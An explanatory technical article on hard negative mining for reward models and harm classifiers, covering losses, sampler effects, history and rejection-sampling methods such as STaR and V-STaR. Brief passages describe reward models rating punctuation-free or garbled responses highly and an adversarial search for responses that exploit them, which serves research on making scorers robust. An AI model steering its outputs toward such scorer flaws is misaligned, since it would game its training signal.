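# Hard negative mining with self-generated samples for reward models and harm classifiers

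## Reward models, harm classifiers and hard negatives

Hard negative mining is a way of choosing training examples in machine learning. A model that has to tell good cases from bad ones learns little from cases it already gets right by a wide margin, so developers look for cases it gets wrong or almost gets wrong and train it on those. Computer-vision researchers used the method for face detection in the 1990s. Developers of language models now apply it to two kinds of scoring model, reward models and harm classifiers, and increasingly have a language model write the difficult examples instead of collecting them from people.

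### Scoring answers and flagging harm

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, higher for a better response. Developers usually make one from an existing language model. They replace the layer that predicts the next word with a linear layer that turns the model's last internal state into a score, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) started as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open language model with 72 billion parameters, and was trained on pairs of responses where people had preferred one over the other.

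Suppose a shop asks a language model for an apology to a customer whose parcel is late. The model writes sixteen drafts, and a reward model scores each one. A draft that admits the delay and offers a refund scores 1.7, and a draft that blames the customer scores −0.4. The shop receives the highest-scoring draft. This is best-of-N sampling with N = 16.

The other main use is reinforcement learning, where the scores change the language model itself. The model under training, called the policy, writes responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, write out the usual objective, which the policy $\pi$ maximises:

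$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi(x)}\left[R_\theta(x,y)-\beta\, D_{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{SFT}(\cdot|x)\right)\right]$$

$x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $R_\theta$ is the reward model. The $D_{KL}$ term measures how far the policy has moved from its starting version, $\pi_{SFT}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized.

Both uses favour whatever scores highly, whether or not the score is deserved. Bukharin and colleagues found that leading reward models gave high scores to some responses with no punctuation and some with random text in the middle.

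A harm classifier labels a text harmful or harmless, normally by estimating the probability of harm and comparing it with a threshold. An input guard reads the user's prompt before the policy answers. It would stop a request such as "Write a text message that looks like it comes from my bank, so that people send me their PINs." An output guard reads the response, so it can catch the finished scam message even if the user asked for it as a line of dialogue in a story. An activation probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that reads the policy's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes text. If the user asks for the scam message in a roundabout way, the probe may still detect an activation pattern associated with fraud in its training examples. The probe needs little extra compute because the policy computes the activations anyway.

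### The two losses

Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the model is wrong. Reward models mostly use the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_\ell)}\left[\log\sigma\left(R_\theta(x,y_w)-R_\theta(x,y_\ell)\right)\right]$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_\ell$ is the rejected one, and the sigmoid $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Applying the sigmoid to the chosen score minus the rejected score gives the modeled probability that a judge would prefer the chosen response. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half and the loss is about 0.69. If the chosen score is higher by 6, the loss is about 0.002.

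Reward-model training depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats this training as logistic regression on score differences, and the score as a proxy fitted to comparisons, with no absolute meaning.

Harm classifiers commonly use binary cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,t)}\left[t\log p_\psi(x)+(1-t)\log(1-p_\psi(x))\right]$$

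The target $t$ is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one, and $p_\psi(x)$ is the classifier's probability of harm. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. A harmless prompt has a loss of 2.3 if its harm probability is 0.9, and 0.01 if that probability is 0.01.

The Bradley–Terry loss is binary cross-entropy with the preferred item always listed first. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a paper on ethical choices by self-driving cars, trains a reward model with binary cross-entropy, where $p$ is the probability that an annotator prefers the first of two driving sequences and the target records whether the annotator did. But a harm classifier has a fixed threshold, so adding a constant to its raw output would change which texts it blocks. Its negatives help determine which texts fall on each side of that threshold, while a reward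 model's negatives determine the ranking of responses to one prompt.

### What counts as a negative, and as a hard one

The negative is the rejected response in a pair for a reward model, but a harmless example for a harm classifier. Objectionable text, such as the scam message, is therefore a negative for a reward model and a positive for a harm classifier. A hard negative for the classifier would be an innocent question such as "How do I spot a text message that pretends to come from my bank?", and a hard positive is a harmful request that looks innocent.

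"False negative" also has two meanings. In classifier evaluation, it means a harmful text that the classifier missed. The false negative rate is the share of harmful examples missed, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless examples flagged. In work on mining, the phrase often means a training negative that should be a positive. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which presents models for searching document images, uses it this way. "Mislabelled negative" is a clearer name for these examples. The two meanings are connected, since training a classifier on a harmful prompt labelled harmless teaches it to miss similar prompts.

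A user asks, "My train leaves at 14:40 and takes 95 minutes. When do I arrive?" Here are four responses, with made-up reward model scores and the Bradley–Terry loss for each wrong response when paired with the right one.

| Response | Score | Loss | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| "16:15. 95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes, and 14:40 plus 1 hour 35 minutes is 16:15." | 2.0 | – | Correct (chosen) |
| "Trains run on steel rails." | −4.0 | 0.002 | Easy negative |
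| "Happy to help! 95 minutes is just under an hour and a half, so expect to pull in at about 16:00. Do allow for delays." | 2.4 | 0.91 | Hard negative |
| "16:05. 95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes, and 14:40 plus 1 hour 35 minutes is 16:05." | −0.5 | 0.08 | Near miss |

An easy negative scores far below the positive, so the model learns almost nothing from it. A hard negative scores nearly as high as the positive, or higher, as the friendly wrong answer does here. Close pairs like this one produce the largest updates to the model, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* calls a form of implicit hard-example mining.

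A near miss, by contrast, is defined by how it is constructed. It differs from an example of the opposite label in one decisive respect, here the arrival time. It need not be hard, and this imaginary reward model can do the sum and gives the wrong time a low score. A weaker model might score the last response at 1.9, which would make the near miss a hard negative too. A near miss remains one throughout training, even as its hardness changes.

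### Where self-generated examples come from

"Self-generated" can mean several things. Often, developers sample several responses from the policy and treat the poor ones as negatives. The samples are on-policy if they come from the policy's current version. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) studies a common recipe of this sort, which labels the best of N responses as chosen and labels either a random one of the rest or the worst one as rejected. Using the worst response gives a clear contrast but tends to make the negative easy.

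In other work, the scorer's outputs guide how examples are generated. Bukharin and colleagues train a separate policy to produce responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores low. Other methods prompt a model from the same family as the policy or the scorer to write specific kinds of examples, such as harmless questions that mention weapons. Policy samples contain the policy's own mistakes, and a guided search finds the scorer's mistakes. Prompted examples show what a model writes when asked for a mistake, which may not resemble either.

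Whatever the source, the work runs in a loop, and each step has its own way of failing.

1. Generate. A sampler supplies candidates, whether by random draws, edits, policy samples or an adversarial search. If it produces only a few kinds of mistake, coverage suffers: the training examples represent a small share of the kinds of input met in use.
2. Label. A person, another model or a verifier (a check, by program or by model, that decides whether an answer is correct) sorts the candidates. A wrong verdict turns a good answer into a mislabelled negative.
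3. Select. Developers keep the negatives that the current scorer finds hard. Mislabelled negatives collect at this step, because a good answer tends to score like one. To limit this, *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* uses only negatives that score below 95% of the positive's score.
4. Train. The scorer updates on the new contrasts. It may learn a shortcut, such as a turn of phrase common to all the generated negatives, in place of the difference that matters.
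5. Generate again. The old negatives are now easy, so the loop restarts with the new scorer or policy. If the scorer also supplies the labels, its errors return as training data and grow firmer.

Bukharin and colleagues ran this loop, adding about 1,000 generated pairs to the human preference data and training a new reward model from scratch in each round. After two rounds, their search stopped finding successful attacks. This is good evidence that the model is robust to that search, but weaker evidence about errors the search was unlikely to find.

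### From near misses to mined errors

The idea of the near miss comes from Patrick Winston, who wrote a program at MIT around 1970 that learned concepts such as "arch" from scenes of toy blocks. *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1972) describes its lessons. The program turned each scene into a network of objects and relations, and stored its first arch as two uprights with a block across them. A teacher then showed it a scene in which the uprights touched and told it that this was not an arch, so the program marked contact as forbidden. When it saw a scene in which nothing held up the top block, it marked support as required. In *Lecture 15* of a 2010 MIT course, Winston observed that true examples always widen the concept here and near misses always narrow it. Each lesson needed only one example because a teacher who knew the answer had picked it. Minsky and Papert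 conceded that examples in the wrong order could mislead the program irreparably.

A face detector examines every small square window of an image, and nearly every window is a possible negative. Sung and Poggio (1994), in *Example-based Learning for View-based Human Face Detection*, kept the number manageable with a "boot-strap" strategy: train on a small set, run the detector on more images, add the windows it wrongly classified as faces as new negatives, and train again. A year later Rowley, Baluja and Kanade, in *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes*, started with 1,000 images of random pixels as non-faces and added up to 250 false detections at a time from pictures of scenery. A typical run selected about 8,000 windows out of 146,212,178. The labels were certain and required no manual work, because the scenery pictures contained no faces and every detection in them was therefore an error.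 Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs applied the same retraining step to pedestrian detection in 2005.

Researchers also applied the idea to text search, where labels are less certain. A dense retriever turns queries and documents into vectors and ranks documents by how close they are to the query. Random documents are too easy to be good negatives, so researchers first used the top results of BM25, an older word-matching method. Those negatives stay fixed and are biased towards exact word matches, as *Remining Hard Negatives for Generative Pseudo Labeled Domain Adaptation* (2025) points out. Later systems took negatives from the retriever's own mistakes. *Boosted Dense Retriever* (2021) describes a procedure in which researchers train a retriever, collect its highest-ranked wrong documents, discard the retriever, train a new one on the harder negatives, and repeat until performance stops improving.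 *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), a survey, calls fixed negatives static and updated ones dynamic.

Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval*, refreshed the negatives during training instead, drawing them from the retriever's own top 200 documents and re-indexing the collection every 10,000 batches. They scored each retriever by averaging one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, counting only the top ten. Random negatives gave 0.261, BM25 negatives 0.299, and the refreshed ones 0.330. A warm-up on BM25 negatives may explain part of that gain, but a retriever given the same warm-up and then trained on a mixture of BM25 and random negatives reached only 0.306. A batch of a few documents from a collection of millions rarely contains a hard negative, and picking the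 hardest one within each batch gave 0.256, slightly worse than random choice.

Dialogue systems that choose a reply from a stock of candidates ran into the same limit. *Avoiding Echo-Responses in a Retrieval-Based Conversation System* (Fedorenko, Smetanin and Rodichev, 2017) studies a model that tended to repeat the user's message back. The paper describes mining in rounds. A first model, trained on random negatives, finds wrong replies that score close to the right one. Those replies are used to train a second model, and so on. In the experiments, however, the researchers mined within each batch and left out any negative that scored above the true reply, because the hardest negatives harmed training. Mining among replies alone did not stop the repetition. The user's own message stayed at or near the top of the ranking until they added such messages to the pool of possible negatives, after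 which it fell to about twentieth place on average. Average precision, a measure of ranking quality, rose from 0.12 to 0.17. Deleting exact copies from the original model's output achieved most of that gain without any mining, raising average precision to 0.16.

In *Challenging Instances are Worth Learning*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) generated negatives instead of searching for existing ones. In one of their examples, a customer asks a shop how non-woven fabric differs from cotton. A random reply about a shipping address is easy to reject, but their model accepted "Non-woven clothes are out of stock now", which shares words with the conversation but doesn't answer the question. To generate many such replies, they scrambled the conversation, had a language model answer the scrambled version, and kept the answer to which the language model gave the lowest probability as a reply to the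 original. Choosing the least likely answer reduces the risk of labelling a good reply as a negative, but it probably also makes the negatives easier to reject.

BERT, a standard model, ranked the right reply first in 66.1% of cases on shop conversations, up from 61.0%. On conversations from the social network Douban, the share rose only from 45.4% to 45.9%. Qiu and colleagues also trained BERT on generated replies from an earlier project, whose creators had intended them as middling replies, better than random ones. Using these replies as plain negatives lowered the Douban figure to 42.4%.

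## Why the choice of negatives decides what is learned

Qiu and colleagues could raise or lower a model's accuracy by changing only its negatives. The loss functions explain why: the negatives determine how large an update each comparison causes and which scores the model assigns after training.

### How much each pair counts

Write $d=R_\theta(x,y_w)-R_\theta(x,y_\ell)$ for the score gap between the chosen and the rejected response. The Bradley–Terry loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(d)$. Its derivative with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d)-1$, which equals $-\sigma(-d)$, so the chain rule gives

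$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\sigma(-d)\left[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(x,y_w)-\nabla_\theta R_\theta(x,y_\ell)\right]$$

The bracket is the direction in parameter space that raises the chosen score relative to the rejected one. The factor in front, $\sigma(-d)$, is the probability the model gives to the wrong ordering. It is 0.018 at a gap of 4, 0.5 at a gap of 0 and 0.88 at a gap of −2. One pair that the model gets wrong by 2 therefore carries as much weight as 49 pairs that it gets right by 4.

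In the train example, the remark about steel rails has a weight of 0.0025, the near miss has 0.076, and the friendly wrong answer has 0.60. The friendly answer has about 240 times the weight of the remark about rails.

*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the size of an update depends on both the misordering weight and the distance between the model's internal states for the two responses. A reward model's last layer computes $R=w\cdot h+b$, where $h$ is the model's final internal state for the prompt and response. The gradient for $w$ is $-\sigma(-d)(h_w-h_\ell)$, so its length is the misordering weight times the distance between the two states. For the rest of the network, the paper derives an upper bound of the same form, assuming that the network responds smoothly.

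This makes the model learn most slowly from near-miss pairs that it can't yet tell apart. Two responses that differ by only one word usually have similar internal states. If two pairs both have a score gap of 0, but the states are 10 units apart in one and 1 unit apart in the other, the second pair moves the last layer a tenth as far.

Xie and colleagues measured this on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs. The reasoning pairs, where the wrong answer may contain a single slip, had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients. Their remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the ratio of its distance to a running average. They tested it on two small language models and two datasets of 80,000 pairs each. In all four combinations, accuracy rose by 3 to 8 points on reasoning pairs and by 1 to 2 points on average overall, with small losses in some other categories. NormBT relies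 on clean labels, because two responses can also be close when they are equally good, and it then magnifies an arbitrary choice between them.

Many contrastive methods compare one positive with several negatives at once. The loss is the negative logarithm of the positive's share in a softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to 1:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+}+\sum_j e^{s_j^-}}$$

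The gradient of the loss with respect to a negative's score equals that negative's softmax share. If the positive scores 2 and three negatives score 1.5, −1 and −3, the gradients for the negatives are about 0.36, 0.03 and 0.004.

| Item | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Softmax share | Part of the push from the negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2 | 7.39 | 0.601 | – |
| Hardest negative | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.365 | 91% |
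| Second negative | −1 | 0.37 | 0.030 | 8% |
| Third negative | −3 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 1% |

The hardest negative supplies about 91% of the push. Replacing it with another negative that scores −1 would reduce the total push from 0.40 to 0.10. Developers can increase the hardest negative's share by dividing all scores by a number below 1, called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the share rises to 99%.

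### Sampling by hardness

The loss can only weight the negatives it receives, and a random sampler rarely finds a hard one. Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, built the preference into the sampler. They worked with image encoders, models that turn an image into a vector, and scored two images by the inner product of their vectors. For an image $x$, their sampler picks a negative $x^-$ with probability

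$$q_\beta(x^-)\propto e^{\beta\,f(x)\cdot f(x^-)}\,p(x^-)$$

where $f$ is the encoder and $p$ is the ordinary distribution of images. The parameter $\beta$ sets the hardness. At $\beta=0$ the sampler draws at random. If the three negatives in the table were equally common, each would have a one-in-three chance. At $\beta=1$ the chances become 91%, 8% and 1%. The loss then applies its own exponential weighting on top, so the hardest negative accounts for about 99% of the expected push.

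The method uses importance sampling rather than drawing from this distribution directly. It takes an ordinary random batch and multiplies each negative's contribution by $e^{\beta f(x)\cdot f(x^-)}$, divided by the batch average of that factor. This takes two extra lines of code. The full method also estimates and subtracts the contribution of negatives that belong to the same class as $x$. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the loss approaches the highest value that any choice of true negatives could produce, so increasing $\beta$ moves training from the average case towards the worst case.

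Robinson and colleagues compared the method with SimCLR, a standard contrastive method that uses random negatives. A simple classifier trained on the resulting vectors gained 7.3 points on the image dataset STL10 and 3 on CIFAR100. On CIFAR10, the small gain disappeared with larger batches. Raising $\beta$ did not always help, and could lower accuracy. When they used class labels to supply true positives, accuracy rose with $\beta$ until it levelled off. They concluded that the usual decline occurs because a high $\beta$ first picks out negatives that are unrecognised members of the same class.

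### Negatives from the model's own distribution

Those experiments show that hard negatives can work, but not what training on them approximates. Zhang and Stratos (2021), in *Understanding Hard Negatives in Noise Contrastive Estimation*, answer that question for tasks with a finite set of labels. Their main test is entity linking, in which a model matches a phrase in a text about a fictional world to the right entry among tens of thousands of descriptions.

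With unlimited compute, one would train with the cross-entropy loss over all labels. A softmax over the labels' scores gives the model's distribution $p_\theta(y|x)$, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. Its gradient with respect to the score of label $y$ is $p_\theta(y|x)-\text{pop}(y|x)$, where pop is the true distribution. Gradient descent therefore lowers each label's score in proportion to how much the model overestimates its probability.

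This requires a score for every label at every update. The contrastive loss scores only a list of $K$ labels, the correct one and $K-1$ negatives. Its gradient has the same form, except that another quantity, $\gamma_\theta(y|x)$, replaces $p_\theta(y|x)$. This is the probability that label $y$ gets onto the list and then wins a draw from the softmax over that list. Subtracting one gradient from the other gives the bias, which is their Theorem 3.1:

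$$b(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y\left[p_\theta(y|x)-\gamma_\theta(y|x)\right]\nabla_\theta s_\theta(x,y)$$

The sampler controls $\gamma$. Suppose a model choosing among 1,000 labels gives the correct one a probability of 0.6, one confusable wrong label 0.399, and the other 998 a combined 0.001. Cross-entropy over all the labels pushes the confusable label down with a strength of 0.399. With one random negative per update, that label is on the list on average once in 999 updates, and the average push is only 0.0004. If the sampler instead draws the negative from the model's own distribution, excluding the correct label, the confusable label is on the list in 99.75% of updates, and the average push is 0.398, almost the same as with full cross-entropy.

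In entity linking, Zhang and Stratos measured how often a retriever's top 64 results included the correct entry. The figure was 81.8% with random negatives and 84.9% with hard negatives, which were drawn from the model's distribution. For a more elaborate retriever, the figures were 87.6% and 88.7%, and an equal mix of random and hard negatives did best, at 89.6%. In one test passage, a character called Mehrunes Dagon destroys the town of Mournhold. The retriever trained on random negatives returned entries that shared names with the passage, such as the one on Mehrunes Dagon. The retriever trained on hard negatives included the correct entry, "Sack of Mournhold", in its top results. Zhang and Stratos suggest that matching names is enough to reject a random entry but not a hard one.

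Theorem 3.2 goes further and wrongly states that the bias is exactly zero if the negatives are independent draws from $p_\theta$ and $p_\theta$ already equals the true distribution. A counterexample has two labels with true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a model that has both right, and one negative per update. The first label is correct and the second is the negative in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of updates, and the reverse happens equally often. In the remaining updates, the correct label and the negative are the same, so the scores don't change. The contrastive loss is therefore lowest when both labels have equal scores, and training moves the model away from the true probabilities. In the formula, $p$ for the first label is 0.8 and $\gamma$ is 0.896. The published proof fails because it assigns a label a nonzero probability even on lists that do not contain it.

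Theorem 3.1 still holds, and the bias vanishes whenever $\gamma$ equals $p$. They are equal if the list contains every label once, and nearly equal if one label has almost all the probability. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 in the two-label case, they differ by less than 0.01. Zhang and Stratos ran a simulation with 1,000 labels, a true distribution concentrated on a few of them, and four negatives per update. The measured bias shrank towards zero as the model improved, while with random negatives it did not. The practical advice therefore still applies to tasks where one answer is clearly right, although the exact guarantee no longer holds.

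Their third theorem treats mining as a game in which an adversary picks $K-1$ different wrong labels to maximize the loss, and the model adjusts to minimize it. Every negative adds its $e^{s}$ to the denominator of the loss, so the adversary does best by picking the wrong labels with the highest scores. Developers who mine the top-ranked errors make the same choice, which serves a different aim from reducing the bias. A wrong label with a probability of 0.01 would appear on few lists drawn from the model's distribution, but it would be on every list of top errors if it ranked first.

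The negatives most like the positives are not always the best ones. *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) treats contrastive training as a statistical problem, in which a model learns a data distribution by distinguishing the data from artificial noise. The noise that gives the most accurate estimate generally differs from the data distribution. In the limiting cases solved in the paper, the best noise emphasises regions where the Fisher score, the derivative of the model's log-probability with respect to its parameters, changes quickly.

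This is harder to apply to open-ended text. With a finite label set, a program can score every label, sample from $p_\theta$ exactly and remove the correct label, leaving only wrong ones. A reward model has to score any text, so a program can't sum $e^{R}$ over all the possibilities, and without a length limit the sum may be infinite. Removing the chosen response also leaves many other good responses among the possible negatives.

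The reward model can't generate responses either, so the negatives come from a separate policy with its own probabilities. If that policy was trained against the reward model and maximises the reinforcement learning objective in the first section, it generates response $y$ with probability proportional to $\pi_{SFT}(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is now the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{SFT}$. Its samples lean towards texts that the reward model scores highly, but only among texts that the starting model was likely to generate. Samples from a policy that wasn't trained against the reward model have no such tendency.

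### The score as a ratio

The sampler also affects which scores minimize the training loss. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, studied a ranking loss that subtracts $\log q(y)$ from each score, where $q(y)$ is the probability that the sampler draws $y$. They proved that with this correction the model recovers the true distribution of labels given the input, even with one negative per example. The proof assumes a finite label set, a sampler that can draw every label and a scoring function flexible enough to fit the true distribution.

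Reward-model training normally makes no such correction, so the sampler stays in the score. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, restate the result for the Bradley–Terry loss. If the scorer can take any form, and leaving out a scale factor, the best score is

$$s^\star(x,y)=\log\frac{p(y|x)}{\bar q(y|x)}+C$$

where $p$ is the distribution of positives, $\bar q$ is the distribution of negatives and $C$ is a constant.

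In the proof, response $a$ is the positive and response $b$ the negative with frequency $p(a)\bar q(b)$, and the roles are reversed with frequency $p(b)\bar q(a)$. The loss is lowest when the modelled probability that $a$ beats $b$ equals the share of these comparisons in which $a$ is the positive. The score gap is then the logarithm of $p(a)\bar q(b)$ over $p(b)\bar q(a)$, which is the difference between the two responses' values of $\log(p/\bar q)$. This also explains the two-label failure, where the positives and negatives had the same distribution, so $p/\bar q$ was 1 for both labels and their scores were equal.

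The ratio has no separate term for quality. Suppose an answer that opens with a compliment to the user is six times as common among the negatives as among the positives, but its other features are equally common in both. It then scores 1.8 lower (the natural logarithm of 6) than an answer equally common in both, whether or not the compliment does any harm. The scorer learns every difference between the two sets, so Li and colleagues avoided having a language model write the negatives, which would differ from the human-written positives in author, length and style as well as in accuracy.

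They built a reward model for image captions, using captions written by people as positives and mostly edited versions of those captions as negatives. In one example, the caption describes two horses next to a red fence, and the edit makes the fence blue. A toy model in their appendix shows the effect of such edits, assuming that 80% of captions are accurate, whatever the topic. If the negatives are captions of other images, accuracy is equally common among positives and negatives, so it cancels out of the ratio the scorer learns. The scorer then learns whether a caption fits the image's topic, but gives accurate and inaccurate captions on that topic the same score. If each negative is instead the positive with its accuracy switched, the topic is the same in both, and accurate captions score higher by log(0.8/0.2) = 1.4. This happens even though the negative is the accurate caption in a fifth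 of the pairs.

When Li and colleagues trained a model using only captions of other images as negatives, it ordered 99% of such pairs correctly but did worse than the untrained model on a general benchmark. They attribute the worse result partly to the model using length and style as shortcuts, so the cancelling of accuracy does not fully explain it.

Several assumptions behind the formula fail in practice:

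- The negative must be independent of the positive it meets. An edited copy is not. In the caption experiments, each positive met eight negatives, one of them its own edit, so an eighth of the comparisons broke the assumption. In an example from the paper, two responses have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the edit turns each into the other. The formula puts their scores log 16 apart, and the actual loss puts them log 11 apart. If every positive met only its own edit, as in a dataset of ordinary pairs, the gap would be log 4. The order survives, but the size of the gap does not.
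- Any response that can occur on one side must be possible on the other. If a response occurs only among the negatives, its ratio is zero and its ideal score is minus infinity, so training never settles. The caption of a different image is a response of this kind.
- The scorer must be able to take any form. Li and colleagues trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen vision-language model, which cannot represent the ratio exactly.

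They have a separate result for the linear case. Let $d=h^+-h^-$ now be the vector of differences between the features of a positive and a negative, and let the score be $w\cdot h$. Add a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to keep the weights small. Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\lambda w^\star=\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-w^\star\cdot d)\,d\right]$$

The learned direction is an average of the difference vectors, each weighted by the probability of misordering the pair, the same weight that appeared in the gradient at the start of this section. The sampler determines which difference vectors enter the average, so two samplers generally lead to different rewards. This corollary is also an idealisation, because the actual scorers were trained with AdamW, a common optimiser that scales the steps for each parameter separately and so settles at a different point. The findings about those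 scorers therefore rely on measurements.

### Same positives, opposite rewards

A toy example shows how much the sampler can affect what the scorer learns. People ask a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets. Two numbers, detail and caution, describe each answer, and both are 1 for every chosen answer. Sampler A produces reckless answers with detail 2 and caution 0, while sampler B produces evasive answers with detail 0 and caution 2. The scorer is linear, and $\lambda$ is 0.1.

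| | Trained with sampler A | Trained with sampler B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference vector (detail, caution) | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Learned weights | −1.06, 1.06 | 1.06, −1.06 |
| Score of a chosen answer (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Score of the negatives it trained on | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| Score of a flat refusal (0, 3) | 3.2 | −3.2 |
| Score of a very reckless answer (3, 0) | −3.2 | 3.2 |

Both scorers order all their training pairs correctly and by the same margin, but their weights are exactly opposite. In best-of-N sampling, the first would pick a flat refusal over a good answer, and the second would pick very reckless advice. Using both samplers equally doesn't help the linear scorer, because the two difference vectors cancel and both weights become zero. A linear score can't be highest at a middle value, but a nonlinear scorer could learn from the mixture that the balanced answer is best.

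Real models show milder versions of this. Li and colleagues ranked their edited captions by how much each edit lowered the score from CLIP, a model that rates how well a text matches an image. They trained one scorer on the quarter with the largest drops and another on the quarter with the smallest. The two performed almost equally on the benchmark used for development, getting 59.7% and 60.3% of pairs right, but they differed on other tests. The scorer trained on the smallest drops did better on pairs that test for made-up details (78.4% against 72.0%), while the other did better on reasoning pairs (63.4% against 56.8%).

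An experiment on text provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, cut web pages about mathematics into an opening and a continuation. The true continuation was the positive, and the other continuations in the batch were the negatives. When they cut only between sentences, accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose by at most 0.8 points over the untrained model. When they allowed cuts anywhere, it rose by up to 7.7 points. They explain that cutting anywhere leaves neighbouring passages from one page in the same batch, so the scorer can no longer rely on topic. But when a cut falls mid-sentence, the true continuation also has to fit the opening grammatically. The change therefore altered the positives too, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from harder negatives.

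Harder negatives can also make a model lose features it had already learned. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) trained encoders on images that varied in colour, shape and texture. With easy negatives, the encoders represented colour well but shape and texture poorly. Raising $\beta$ or lowering the temperature improved the representation of shape and texture but worsened that of colour. The researchers also proved an idealised version of this effect, in which any encoder that minimises the loss discards a feature if the positive and all the negatives agree on it. Hard negatives are hard because they tend to agree with the positive on the features the encoder already uses.

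Matching the two responses in a pair on a feature has a weaker effect on a reward model. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so pairs matched for length give the model no information about how length should affect the score, and they don't teach it to ignore length. Li and colleagues trained scorers mostly on pairs matched for length, but on one benchmark category a smaller model still favoured short answers and a larger one favoured long answers.

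## Collecting a model's failed answers by rejection sampling

The policy's own failed answers are the easiest realistic negatives to get. They have much the same style as its correct answers, so a reward model has fewer shortcuts for telling the two apart than it would if another author had written the negatives. Developers collect them by rejection sampling, which means drawing many answers from the policy and testing each one to find the failures.

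1. Choose a prompt with a known answer, such as a maths problem, or with a set of tests, such as a coding task.
2. Sample N answers from the policy.
3. Run a verifier on each answer. It compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the code against the tests.
4. Pair the answers that pass, as positives, with the answers that fail, as negatives.

If the policy answers the train question sixteen times and thirteen answers give the correct time, 16:15, pairing each of them with each of the three failures gives 13 × 3 = 39 pairs. For the reward model in the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024), developers sampled six answers to each of 361,000 English and 257,000 Chinese problems, dropped every problem whose answers were all correct or all wrong, and ranked correct answers above incorrect ones for the rest.

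### From discarded failures to trained verifiers

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used a model's failed answers as well as its correct ones as training data. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on grade-school maths problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each solution by its final answer. They then trained a second model on these individually labelled solutions, rather than on pairs, to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. They called this second model a verifier, but it is a reward model in the sense used here because it scores responses.

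At test time they used best-of-100 sampling, which improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Accuracy rose as they sampled up to 400 solutions per problem, then fell with more, which they attributed to wrong solutions that the scorer rated highly. A large generator with a small scorer did much better than the reverse, so they suspected that the scorer often relied on coarse cues.

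They stopped fine-tuning the generator after two passes through the data. With further training, its samples became too similar, and it solved a smaller share of problems at least once in 100 attempts. Variety also matters for negatives, since a model trained on them learns little more from a hundred copies of one mistake than from one copy.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a policy but no reward model. The policy wrote a chain of reasoning for each question, and they fine-tuned it on the chains that reached the right answer, discarded the rest and repeated the process. Questions the policy always failed gave them nothing to train on, so they showed it the correct answer, had it write reasoning that led there, and removed the hint before training. On a test of common-sense questions, their 6-billion-parameter model scored 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a model 30 times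 larger.

Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, kept the failures. In each of three rounds they sampled 16 answers per problem, added the correct ones to the policy's training data, and added all of them to the training data for a scorer. They trained the scorer with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry loss with this score:

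$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{V(y|x)}{G_{SFT}(y|x)}$$

$V$ is the model being trained, $G_{SFT}$ is the model it starts from, and $\beta$ controls how close $V$ stays to $G_{SFT}$. At test time, Hosseini and colleagues ranked answers by $V(y|x)$ alone.

With Llama 2 models, V-STaR beat earlier self-training and verification methods by 6 to 17 points on maths and 4 to 12 on code. Sampling 16 answers in each of three rounds worked better than sampling 48 in a single round, probably because a better policy makes subtler mistakes. A fourth round on coding problems added only 0.3 points.

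The same experiments suggest that results for policies may not carry over to reward models. A language model trained with DPO can score answers or, as a policy, generate them, and Hosseini and colleagues tested their scorer in both roles. After 2,000 updates, it had become much better at picking correct answers but worse at generating them.

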